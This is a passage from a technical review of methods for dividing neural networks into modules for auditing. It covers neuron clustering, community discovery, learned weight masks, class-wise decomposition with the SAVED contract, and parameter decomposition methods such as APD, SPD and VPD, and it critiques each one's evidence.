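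Those values may be too low. The published algorithm runs k-means separately on the neurons that feed into a layer and the neurons that receive its output, and has no step for matching the two sets of groups. If the code doesn't match them either, the two halves of a real module could get different labels, and C would count the module's weights as crossing a boundary.

The researchers then trained networks to have a high C. They arbitrarily divided the neurons into four equal groups and added a reward for C to the training objective. Two rounds of fine-tuning raised C for Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) perfectly with its groups completely separate.

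But the groups did not become more specialised. Golechha and colleagues tested each group by ablating it and by ablating all the others. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the groups in an ordinary network specialised just as much. They also fine-tuned Gemma, a language model, on chemistry questions. Its groups hardly specialised by type of question with or without the reward, and the version with the reward performed worse.

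One likely reason is that the reward discourages connections between groups but doesn't require the groups to do different jobs. Each group can therefore learn a bit of every job, much as four small networks would if they were trained together and their answers were added up. In the language models, the researchers also applied the reward only to the neuron layers, so the attention heads could still carry information between groups.

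The training made circuits smaller in the CIFAR-10 network. Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that the network didn't need for a given class and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in a network trained without the reward had 61% more parameters on average. Deleted cross-links can't explain this difference, because they made up only 0.37% of the parameters by the researchers' count. Smaller circuits would save an auditor work, but the auditor would need a network trained this way, and the result comes from small image classifiers.

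### Grouping neurons and prompts together

Another approach ignores the weights and groups neurons by when they are active. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They ran 8,400 prompts through each model, 1,200 from each of seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and ethics. They recorded the average size of each neuron's activation on each prompt, then rescaled these values so that each neuron averaged zero across the prompts.

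This produces a large table with a row for each neuron and a column for each prompt. Yu and colleagues divide the rows and the columns at the same time, so a module consists of some neurons and the prompts on which those neurons are unusually active. The researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which jobs to look for. The score for a division is

score = ξ × B, with B = K / Σ [1 / (|U| × |S|)]

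where ξ, the activation modularity, is the average rescaled activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in the same module. K is the number of modules, |U| is the number of neurons in a module and |S| is the number of prompts. B, the balance score, falls sharply if any module is very small. Yu and colleagues included it because maximising ξ alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

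The search algorithm, IterD, starts from a rough division, such as one made by k-means. It takes each neuron in turn, tries it in every module and leaves it where the score is highest. Then it does the same with each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. Like Bunch, it can get stuck at a division that no single move improves.

The balance score can also produce the wrong modules. Suppose a model has 90 neurons for code and 10 for poetry, and the researcher tests it on 50 prompts of each kind. Each neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on its own kind of prompt and −1 on the other. The correct division has a ξ of 1 and a B of 900, so it scores 900. Moving 14 code neurons into the poetry module lowers ξ to 0.72 but raises B to 1,824, so the score rises to 1,313. IterD would make these moves one at a time, because each one improves the score.

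On the Qwen2.5 models, IterD beat five standard clustering methods on this score for every number of modules, but the other methods weren't designed to maximise it. A better test used the average activation of each module as a short description of a prompt. A simple classifier then had to guess the prompt's category from that description, for 1,400 prompts that had played no part in finding the modules. Guessing at random would be right 14% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results with one of the two classifiers:

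| Number of modules | IterD | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

So the modules clearly carry information about the type of prompt, though IterD's lead is small when there are ten or more modules. The comparison doesn't include random groups of neurons, which might also do fairly well, since an average over thousands of randomly chosen neurons can still reflect the topic.

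Yu and colleagues had a language model name each module from the prompts that activated it most. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20 modules, and with 20 the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. But in an example with five modules, the descriptions were role-play instructions, short queries, non-English text, creative writing and programming problems. The first three describe the form of the prompt at least as much as a task the model performs.

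### One module per neuron

Yu and colleagues put every neuron in exactly one module. They describe this as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function, and suggest looking afterwards for other modules it takes part in. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), which adapts methods from brain scanning, assumes instead that one neuron can belong to several functional modules. This matters for an audit because if a neuron does 60% of its work for coding and 40% for mathematics, a partition lists it under coding and hides the connection between the two. A partition also has to assign neurons that the model uses for nearly everything to a single module, although they belong to none in particular.

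The paper calls its modules "decoupled", but Yu and colleagues report no ablations. Their evidence is that each set of neurons is active on its own prompts and much less active on the others. This correlation doesn't show that the model could still code without the mathematics module.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguish between grouping neurons by upstream and by downstream information, roughly what drives a neuron and what the neuron affects. Yu and colleagues use only upstream information. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use both and check the results by ablation. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate how much it affected the predicted next token. They kept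 the top five neurons in each layer for each prompt and linked pairs that appeared together much more often than expected by chance. They then used the standard Leiden algorithm to find tightly linked groups, which they call communities.

A community passes their test on a prompt if ablating it changes the prediction a lot, while ablating all the other neurons in the same layers changes it very little. They leave intact a few neurons that are almost always important. They also check that ablating both together changes the prediction, since otherwise those layers wouldn't matter for that prompt. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities stay the same.

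One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Ablating the six gives a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gives a median divergence of 0.053. These ablations are much stronger evidence than a pattern of activity. Removing any single member of the community did almost no damage, which confirms that auditors who ablate one neuron at a time could miss such a group.

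Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, but their coverage is low. A community could account for the work of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. The published examples are mostly small jobs such as grammar, formatting, arithmetic and copying names from earlier in the text, which are far from the abilities that worry a safety auditor. The tests also leave the attention heads and all the other layers running. Still, an incomplete list of groups that pass an ablation test is probably more useful to an auditor than a complete but untested partition.

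Grouping components larger than neurons has been less successful. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked components of three Llama models by the skills each seemed to support. The resulting skill groups did not match standard categories from psychology such as memory and language. When Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the components that matched a skill, those components' weights changed more than the weights of random components did, but accuracy on the skill was not clearly better, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

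### Turning layers into experts

Engineers also group neurons to reduce the computation a model needs. In a dense model, every neuron processes every token, though most barely respond. To convert it into a mixture-of-experts model, engineers sort each layer's neurons into groups, called experts, and add a router that chooses which experts process each token.

*ExpertWeaver* (2026) puts the most consistently active neurons into one shared expert that always runs, and sorts the rest by their activity patterns. This avoids forcing general-purpose neurons into a specialised module. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) works on image models. It groups the activation patterns that different inputs produce, using an algorithm that sets the number of groups automatically. It then builds an expert for each group from the neurons whose activity varies most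 within that group. Two experts can share a neuron.

Successfully converting a layer into experts is weak evidence that it contains modules. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so if every expert runs, any grouping gives exactly the original output. *MLPMoE* (2025) uses this to split the weights into branches without clustering, training or sample data. The grouping only matters once the router skips experts. If accuracy then stays the same, the skipped neurons weren't needed for those tokens. But the experts that run still add their outputs to the same residual stream, where later layers can combine them, and an attacker's prompt might activate an expert that the test prompts never did.

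### Signs that a grouping has failed

Very unequal sizes, like those behind the near-zero n-cuts that Filan and colleagues rejected, are the easiest sign to spot. But equal sizes aren't reassuring if the method forces them. With K modules, the balance score used by Yu and colleagues can't exceed the number of neurons times the number of prompts, divided by K². The largest Qwen2.5 model has about 530,000 neurons, and IterD's balance scores for it are 96% to 98% of that maximum, so the modules are nearly equal in size whether there are 5 or 20. Programming, translation and creative writing are unlikely to all need the same number of neurons.

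A good grouping should also hold up when the number of groups changes. Filan and colleagues found that most of their pruned networks beat all their shuffled copies with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none of the 40 networks did with 2. Scores often don't show which number is right. In the largest model, the score that Yu and colleagues use falls from 64.6 million with 5 modules to 9.0 million with 20, mostly because smaller modules have a lower balance score. Shilov and colleagues avoid choosing a number by running Leiden at six levels of detail and keeping all the communities, which can overlap. An auditor who needs a single partition could at least check whether increasing the number of groups splits the larger modules into smaller ones, as happened with the writing module, or reshuffles the neurons.

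Finally, a method should give similar divisions each time it is run. K-means depends on its random starting centres, and Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable on the ImageNet networks, so they used 100 random starts instead of the usual 10. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. An auditor can measure stability with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two divisions by checking which pairs of neurons they put together. It is 1 if the divisions are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. It's worth varying the prompts as well as the random starts, and looking separately at the neurons involved in the ability being audited, since a few important neurons may change modules every time even when average agreement is high. A stable division can still be wrong, because a method with a bias, such as the one that moved code neurons into the poetry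 module, can make the same mistake in every run.

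## Finding the part of a network that performs a given task

The methods in the previous section divide a whole network into groups, and the researcher must then work out what each group does. An auditor often starts with a function instead, such as recognising stop signs, and wants to know which part of the network performs it.

Software engineers call the equivalent problem in programs feature location. A feature here is something a program does for its users, such as printing, whereas a network's features are properties of its input. According to *A Taxonomy of Functional Security Features and How They Can Be Located* (2025), feature location is one of the most common things developers do, but it is laborious and error-prone. Developers can label each feature's code as they write it, or search for the code when they need it. *Automated Feature Identification in Web Applications* (2013)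 sorts the search methods into four groups by whether they use the source code's structure, its text, its history, or a record of which code runs while someone uses the feature.

For the last kind, an engineer might, for example, run a word processor twice, print a page in only one of the runs, and look at the code that ran only in that one. As with the learned subspaces described earlier, the engineer has to know what to look for. It is also hard to say how well feature location works in general. *Leveraging Historical Associations between Requirements and Source Code to Identify Impacted Classes* (2018) reports that two surveys agree the field lacks benchmarks.

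Recording which parts run is much less useful for a neural network than for an ordinary program, because every weight takes part in every calculation, even if it only multiplies a zero. Researchers instead look for weights they can remove without harming the network's performance on the task.

### Learning a mask over frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, find these weights by learning a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed. They first train the network normally and then freeze it, so its weights can no longer change. Each weight wᵢ gets a new number lᵢ, and the chance of keeping the weight is

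pᵢ = σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

All the chances start at 0.9, which means that lᵢ is about 2.2. The researchers then repeat three steps:

1. Draw a random mask in which each bᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and replace each weight with bᵢwᵢ.
2. Run the masked network on examples of the chosen function, such as addition problems, and measure its errors.
3. Adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce the errors plus a penalty, α × (l₁ + l₂ + …).

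The penalty pushes every lᵢ down, and only the lᵢ of weights that the function depends on are pushed back up. The final mask keeps the weights whose pᵢ is above 0.5.

The third step needs a gradient, but bᵢ jumps between 0 and 1, so a tiny change in lᵢ usually has no effect on it. Csordás and colleagues therefore first calculate a smooth value, sᵢ = σ(lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)), where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. They round sᵢ to get bᵢ, and calculate the gradient as if they hadn't rounded it. With this noise, bᵢ is 1 with probability exactly pᵢ.

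The mask has to consist of zeros and ones because multiplying weights by other values, such as 0.3 or 5, would be retraining the network. But deleting weights can also create an ability the network didn't have. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mask made a network with random weights perform a task fairly well. To check for this, they applied their masks to only half of a network's layers. If masking had changed how the network did the task, the masked half should no longer have worked with the other half. Accuracy fell only a little, except in one very large network.

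The strength of the penalty, α, also matters. If it is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the function doesn't need, and two functions seem to share more than they do. If it is too strong, the mask loses weights that the function does need. Csordás and colleagues set it by learning a mask for everything the network does, raising α until accuracy starts to drop, and then lowering it slightly. When they learned two masks for the same function in a small image network, the overlap was 93%. (Overlap here means the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either.)

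### Separate copies of the same function

A learned mask shows that some weights are enough for a function. To test whether another function needs them too, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask, removing the weights it had kept and keeping the rest. They did this in ordinary feedforward networks and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on two arithmetic tasks. In the first, the network adds or multiplies two numbers through the same inputs and outputs. In the second, it adds two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs.

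| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First pair's addition | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | First pair's addition | 2% | 100% |

The networks are organized in nearly the opposite way from what a programmer would want. Addition and multiplication are different functions, but removing either one usually ruins the other as well. The two additions are the same function, which a programmer would write once and call twice, but the networks learned it twice in separate weights. Whether two functions share weights seems to depend more on whether they have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they do the same job.

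To check that the method can detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers' input no longer distinguished the two pairs. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers.

One proposed explanation for why networks don't reuse functions is that routing data is hard to learn. To add two pairs of numbers with the same adder, a network has to bring each pair to the adder in the same form and send each answer to a different place. But the weights that move the data also tend to transform it.

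Duplicate functions are a problem for an auditor, who might find a fault in one copy and not know about the other. There can even be spare copies that no mask has marked. When Csordás and colleagues removed one pair's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact, the network still got about 90% of that pair's sums right. So removing a part that can perform a dangerous task doesn't show that the network can no longer perform the task.

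A mask can also be too narrow, because it depends on the examples used to learn it. In one experiment, a network learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. The researchers learned a mask from examples that included "jump" on its own but not with other words. The mask removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump move, and the masked network did badly on the missing combinations. If the network had learned the rules shared by all combinations as reusable parts, the mask should have kept the weights needed for the missing ones. An auditor who locates a function using ordinary prompts could similarly miss the weights that matter for unusual ones.

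The results for image networks were more encouraging. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, to remove any weights that only the excluded class needed. Accuracy on the excluded class fell by 40% to 60%, depending on the class, and accuracy on the others hardly changed. When airplanes were excluded, the network tended to classify them as birds or ships, probably because images of all three often have a blue background. Hod and colleagues had found that ablating a cluster of neurons usually affected the classes fairly evenly, so choosing a function first and then searching for its weights revealed specialised weights that clustering had not.

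### One module for each class

Other researchers wanted to take networks apart so that engineers could reuse the pieces. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split classifiers into one module per class. They trained 16 small networks on four ten-class datasets of handwritten characters and clothes. Every module takes the same image as the original network and outputs yes or no, for example for whether the image is a 5. If exactly one module outputs yes, its class is the final answer. Otherwise, the final answer is the class of the module with the highest confidence.

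Pan and Rajan made a module for recognizing the digit 5 without learning a mask. They ran images of 5s through the network and removed the connections of neurons that stayed inactive. The resulting module classified every image as a 5. They compare this to deleting an if-statement from a program but keeping one of its branches, which then runs every time. To fix this, they restored some of the connections that were active for other digits, then merged the other nine outputs into a single "no".

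The results depended heavily on how much they restored. One version produced modules with very little overlap (0.14 or less) in 14 of the 16 networks, but none of those 14 got more than 24% of the test images right. In the other two networks, the modules were 84% and 96% accurate but overlapped by about half. The version Pan and Rajan chose lost only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on average, but its average overlap was between 0.40 and 0.75, depending on the network. In the networks where it lost no accuracy, only about a third of a module's connections were inactive, so each module still contained most of the original network.

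Pan and Rajan found that their modules were good enough for some repairs. They trained a network on very few images of the digit 5, then replaced its module for 5 with one from a better network, which raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.7%. Combining modules from different datasets worked less well. Ten digit modules and two letter modules together classified 83.4% of images correctly, compared with 91.5% for a network trained on all twelve classes. One plausible reason is that modules from different networks were not trained to give comparable confidence scores.

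Pan and Rajan extended the approach to convolutional networks in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). An extension to recurrent networks followed in 2023. In *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), Rajan's lab reports that adding a module to a translation model can add a language without retraining.

Modules extracted from an already trained network can be large. In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) report that one earlier method kept 76% of the weights in each module, and another kept 57% of the convolution kernels (small filters that each detect a pattern in an image). They argue that the modules are this large because the networks weren't trained to be split up. Their method adds a small network to each layer to select which kernels to use for each image. Training encourages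 the layers to use the same kernels for images of the same class and different kernels for images of different classes. The resulting modules kept only 14.6% of the kernels, and accuracy fell by 1.13 percentage points.

This is a much better separation. Unlike the reward that Golechha and colleagues used, this one depends on the classes, which probably explains why it produced more specialised modules. However, an auditor can't apply the method to a network that somebody else has already trained. It is also slow. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), which proposes training the activations directly instead, reports that the extra networks double training time.

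Qi and colleagues call the overlap between two modules their coupling, but Stevens and colleagues used the word differently. Class modules run in parallel on the same image and pass nothing to each other. Their overlap measures how many parts they share, but it doesn't measure how one part of the original network influences another.

### Three conditions for a decomposition

The studies of class modules judged them mainly by test accuracy. Lee and colleagues think this is too weak, because accuracy is a poor guide to behavior on inputs near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the answer. Suppose an auditor compares a module with the original network on 1,000 inputs, 200 of them near the boundary, and they disagree on 40 of those 200 and on none of the others. They agree on 96% of all the inputs but disagree on 20% of those near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely.

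Lee and colleagues therefore define when a classifier is decomposable. The decomposition has one module per class, and the final answer is the class whose module gives the highest score. It has to meet three conditions, which they describe as a contract between the original model and its parts:

- **Agreement.** The decomposed model disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of the inputs near the boundary.
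- **Separation.** No two modules have an overlap greater than γ.
- **Reduction.** Every module is smaller than the original by at least a share η.

In the experiments, ε is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. Nobody can calculate the exact distance from an input to the boundary of a large network, so the researchers use the gap between the two highest scores instead. The 20% of test inputs with the smallest gaps count as near the boundary.

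The SAVED method begins with a complete copy of the network for each class. It then generates extra inputs close to the boundary. To do this, an attack algorithm changes an input until the network's answer changes. The method then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the original and changed inputs, each time keeping a pair that gets different answers. Next, it learns a mask for each copy using both the original data and these extra inputs. The weights stay frozen, as in the work of Csordás and colleagues, but each mask removes whole neurons or channels, half of them in total. Finally, the method checks the three conditions.

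### Why agreement isn't enough

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of making the modules for BERT-small, a language model trained to sort the encyclopedia entries in the DBPedia dataset into 14 categories. One was Wanda, an existing pruning method that selects what to remove based on the sizes of weights and activations. Another was to keep the neurons whose activations give the most information about the category.

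| Method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED | 0.052 | 0.36 |
| SAVED, with masks that start from the largest weights | 0.127 | 0.92 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| Wanda, removing whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.99 |
| Most informative neurons | 0.349 | 0.87 |

Of the five methods, removing single weights with Wanda produces the decomposed model that agrees most closely with the original, with a disagreement of only 0.0097. But its 14 modules overlap by 99%, so an auditor who checked all of them would be checking nearly the same network 14 times. Agreement alone is therefore not enough to choose a method for auditing.

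Separation and reduction aren't enough either. Two masks that each keep a random half of the neurons share about a quarter of all the neurons and together cover about three quarters, so their overlap (intersection over union) is about 0.33. Random masks would easily meet both conditions, but the modules would probably be useless. Without the reduction condition, one module could be the whole network, as long as every other module was no more than half its size.

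SAVED's largest overlap, 0.36, is close to that of random masks, so its modules are about as distinct as half-size modules chosen independently. This improves on 0.99, but each of the two most similar modules still shares 53% of its neurons with the other. Since each of the 14 modules keeps half the neurons, the average neuron belongs to seven of them. The decomposition is therefore far from a partition, and a fault in one neuron could affect many modules.

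### One pass in two language tasks

On DBPedia, SAVED meets all three conditions. Correcting for sampling error raises the disagreement from 0.052 to 0.064, still well below the limit of 0.1. The correction assumes future inputs will resemble the test data, so it doesn't cover inputs an attacker has designed.

The same model fails on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories. The modules are about as separate as before, with a largest overlap of 0.40, but the disagreement is 0.21, more than twice the limit. All four modules do badly, with disagreements between 0.18 and 0.31. Lee and colleagues suggest that when there are fewer categories, each module has to cover a broader category with the same number of neurons. They note that the two datasets also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

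The two vision models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, fail on CIFAR-10. Removing whole neurons or channels keeps the modules separate but changes too many answers. Removing individual weights can preserve the answers, but then the modules are nearly identical. Lee and colleagues report these results only as passes and failures, so readers cannot tell how close the models came to passing.

From this they conclude that preserving the boundary is "systematically achieved in language tasks" and that vision models resist decomposition. The first claim is much too strong. They tested one small language model, BERT, on two tasks, and it passed only one. The paper's comparison of architectures lists BERT as meeting the contract, which is true for DBPedia but omits the failure on AG News. One success in two tasks is little evidence that language models in general can be decomposed, and they tested no model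 that writes text.

The claim about vision has more support, since both models failed in every configuration, but it rests on a single dataset. Lee and colleagues think they failed because vision models spread the information about each class across many shared features. Even if they are right, the models could still have modules. As Saha and colleagues point out, a rotation can spread two independent computations across every neuron without mixing them, and a mask that removes whole neurons would then damage both. Their retrieval results for vision models are inconclusive, but they are a good reason to try masks over subspaces before concluding that such models can't be decomposed.

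The weights that Csordás and colleagues found for single CIFAR-10 classes are consistent with the failures, because each class could rely on some weights of its own and many shared weights. Removing a class's own weights would then damage only that class, but a module that recognises the class by itself would also need the shared weights.

### A failing module in a passing decomposition

The DBPedia result looks worse when the modules are judged one at a time. The best module disagrees with the original on 1.7% of inputs near the boundary and the median module on 6.8%. The worst disagrees on 50.7%, which is about the same as random guessing because each module answers a yes-or-no question.

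The decomposition still passes because the contract applies only to the combined answer, and one module's score can outweigh another's error. Each module produces a score for its own class and another for the best alternative. Suppose an entry belongs to class 3, and module 8 gives its own class a score of 2 and the best alternative a score of 1. Judged alone, module 8 wrongly assigns the entry to class 8. But if module 3 gives its own class a score of 5, and no other module scores higher, the combined answer is correctly class 3.

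Lee and colleagues accept this because they define decomposability for the combined model. That is probably acceptable for someone who wants to replace a large classifier with 14 smaller models that run together, but it defeats the purpose of checking modules individually. Suppose the unreliable module were the one that recognises requests a system must refuse. An auditor could test it thoroughly, or even prove something about it, and learn very little about how the original network treats borderline requests. The auditor might also report faults that the original doesn't have. Replacing any of the other modules could make things worse, since the new one might not compensate for the same mistakes.

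An auditor who plans to check modules separately should therefore apply the limit of 0.1 to every module. The decomposition of DBPedia would then fail, but at least half of its modules would pass, and the auditor could still use those. Results for these modules may not hold for the original network, because the median module gives a different answer from the original on about one in fifteen of the inputs near the boundary. The auditor would have to examine those inputs in the original network.

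## Splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms

The masks in the previous section keep or remove each weight as a whole. If a weight of 0.8 serves two functions, both masks have to keep all of it, and the two modules overlap. Parameter decomposition can divide the weight, giving 0.5 to one function and 0.3 to the other. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, though most of these values may be zero. Training adjusts the components until they add up to the original weights, each component is simple, and any one input needs only a few of them.

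The components can cut across neurons, attention heads and sometimes layers. The researcher also doesn't have to name the functions in advance, unlike when learning a mask or a subspace.

### Three components from two neurons

The two-neuron network described earlier, which stores the features French, law and chess, makes a convenient example. Its first weight matrix, W₁, turns the three features into two activations. Its second, W₂, turns the activations back into three readings, and any negative reading becomes zero. W₁ is the sum of three components:

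| | W₁ | French component | Law component | Chess component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.87, 0 | 0, 0, −0.87 |

W₂ contains the same numbers with rows and columns swapped, so it splits the same way, and each component has a part in both matrices.

On a French text, the network uses only the French component. Removing all or part of the law and chess components leaves the readings unchanged, while removing the French component sets all three to 0. On a law text, removing the French component leaves the law reading at 1, whereas ablating neuron 1, which also removed French, lowered it to 0.75. The weights of the two neurons can therefore be divided into three modules, even though the neurons themselves can't.

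The separated components still share neurons, so they interfere when an input uses them together. For example, a text about both French and law needs both components, and removing the French one raises the law reading from 0.5 to 1.

Splitting W₁ by rows, with one component per neuron, would also produce components that add up to the original, but a law text would then need both of them. Training therefore has to reward divisions whose components add up to the original and in which each input needs only a few components.

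### The first two methods

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It has three losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. Without it, the components could describe a different network.
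- For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for each input, keeps only those, and penalises any change in the output. This prevents a division in which every input needs every component.
- The simplicity loss penalises components that use more directions or layers than necessary. Otherwise, a single component could contain the whole network.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks, including one that stores 40 features in 10 dimensions and one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. They allowed 130 components for the second network, because some stop being used during training, and 200 for a version with its neurons spread over two layers. In the networks that store features, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7% to 11% too small. In the others, some components also computed part of a second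 function.

APD is impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the network. It is also sensitive to its settings, especially the number of components to keep for each input, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dealt with both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). They split each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can still handle superposition.

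SPD also replaces the gradients with small networks that learn to predict each subcomponent's importance, g, for a given input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, and the output should not change. One loss penalises changes in the output when this happens throughout the network, and another does the same for one layer at a time. A third loss penalises high importance, since otherwise the networks could call everything important. The fourth is APD's faithfulness loss.

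SPD recovered the toy networks' features with sizes within about 3% of the originals, and it worked on a three-layer network that computes 102 functions. Results for the multi-layer networks still varied with the random starting point. SPD's results also contradicted one of APD's findings. APD had split the output weights of the 50-neuron network into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that work together on every input, which makes them a single large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, and they admit they were originally unsure of the right answer. Auditors should treat this disagreement as a warning, because it arose in a network simple enough for researchers to design themselves.

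### Five losses for a language model

In 2026 the same line of work reached a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has five losses:

| What the loss penalises | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Difference between the original weights and the sum | The subcomponents could describe a different network |
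| Changes in output when unimportant subcomponents shrink at random | Training could call necessary subcomponents unimportant |
| Changes in output when a search chooses the most damaging way to shrink them | Errors could go unnoticed because they usually cancel out |
| High importance | Every input could need every subcomponent |
| Importance on many inputs | One subcomponent could combine unrelated mechanisms |

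The search in the third row is the main addition. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant each affect an output, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Removing all of them doesn't change the output, and shrinking each by a random amount typically changes it by about 0.3. But removing only the negative ones changes it by 5.

Testing different combinations also rules out decompositions that have a separate component for every training text, each designed to reproduce the network's output on that text alone. Such a decomposition would need only one component for each text and would reproduce the output perfectly, but it would reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails once training leaves some of the other components switched on, because they make the output wrong.

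The last loss grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a subcomponent is important. If one subcomponent is important on 500 tokens, its penalty is proportional to 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,484. Two that are each important on 250 tokens have a combined penalty of about 3,986, so training can reduce the penalty by splitting the first subcomponent if it contains two mechanisms.

### What VPD found in a small model

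The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, and VPD ended up using about 10,000 of them. An average token needs 205. They then measured how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents. The last column shows how much of its original training the model would have needed to predict equally well.

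| Subcomponents left in | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents reproduce the model closely. Using only the short list for each token is much less accurate, with a loss equivalent to giving the correct next token about 20% less probability on average (geometric mean).

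The model is also vulnerable to a search for damaging combinations. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83, and after 160 steps it is 25.3. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition should be considerably more robust than it is, but they have no firm rule for how robust is enough. They don't want complete robustness, because a search can exploit the harmless interference that comes with superposition.

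Decomposing the model took about 13 billion tokens of text, compared with 52 billion for training it. Decomposition takes more computation per token, however, because each step includes several rounds of the adversarial search and also trains a network to predict importance. That network's residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, while the model's is 768. The settings also still need a lot of tuning.

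Another problem is that different runs produce different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from a run with another random seed. The average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where identical subcomponents score 1 and untrained ones score 0.01. The number in use was much more stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. Even if they are right, two auditors who decomposed the same model could get quite different lists of parts.

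VPD has an advantage over transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a model's layers. Transcoders can learn to compensate for each other's errors. Some worked well when each received the original model's activations but raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's output. VPD raised it by about 0.3 to 0.4 in both cases. The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but an auditor who wants to know how the original model works should probably prefer parts that don't depend on such compensation.

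### The largest models so far

The VPD researchers describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a post also called *Interpreting language model parameters*. The first test on larger models makes that claim look optimistic. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on one weight matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four examples that activated one component and one example that belonged to another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

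| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

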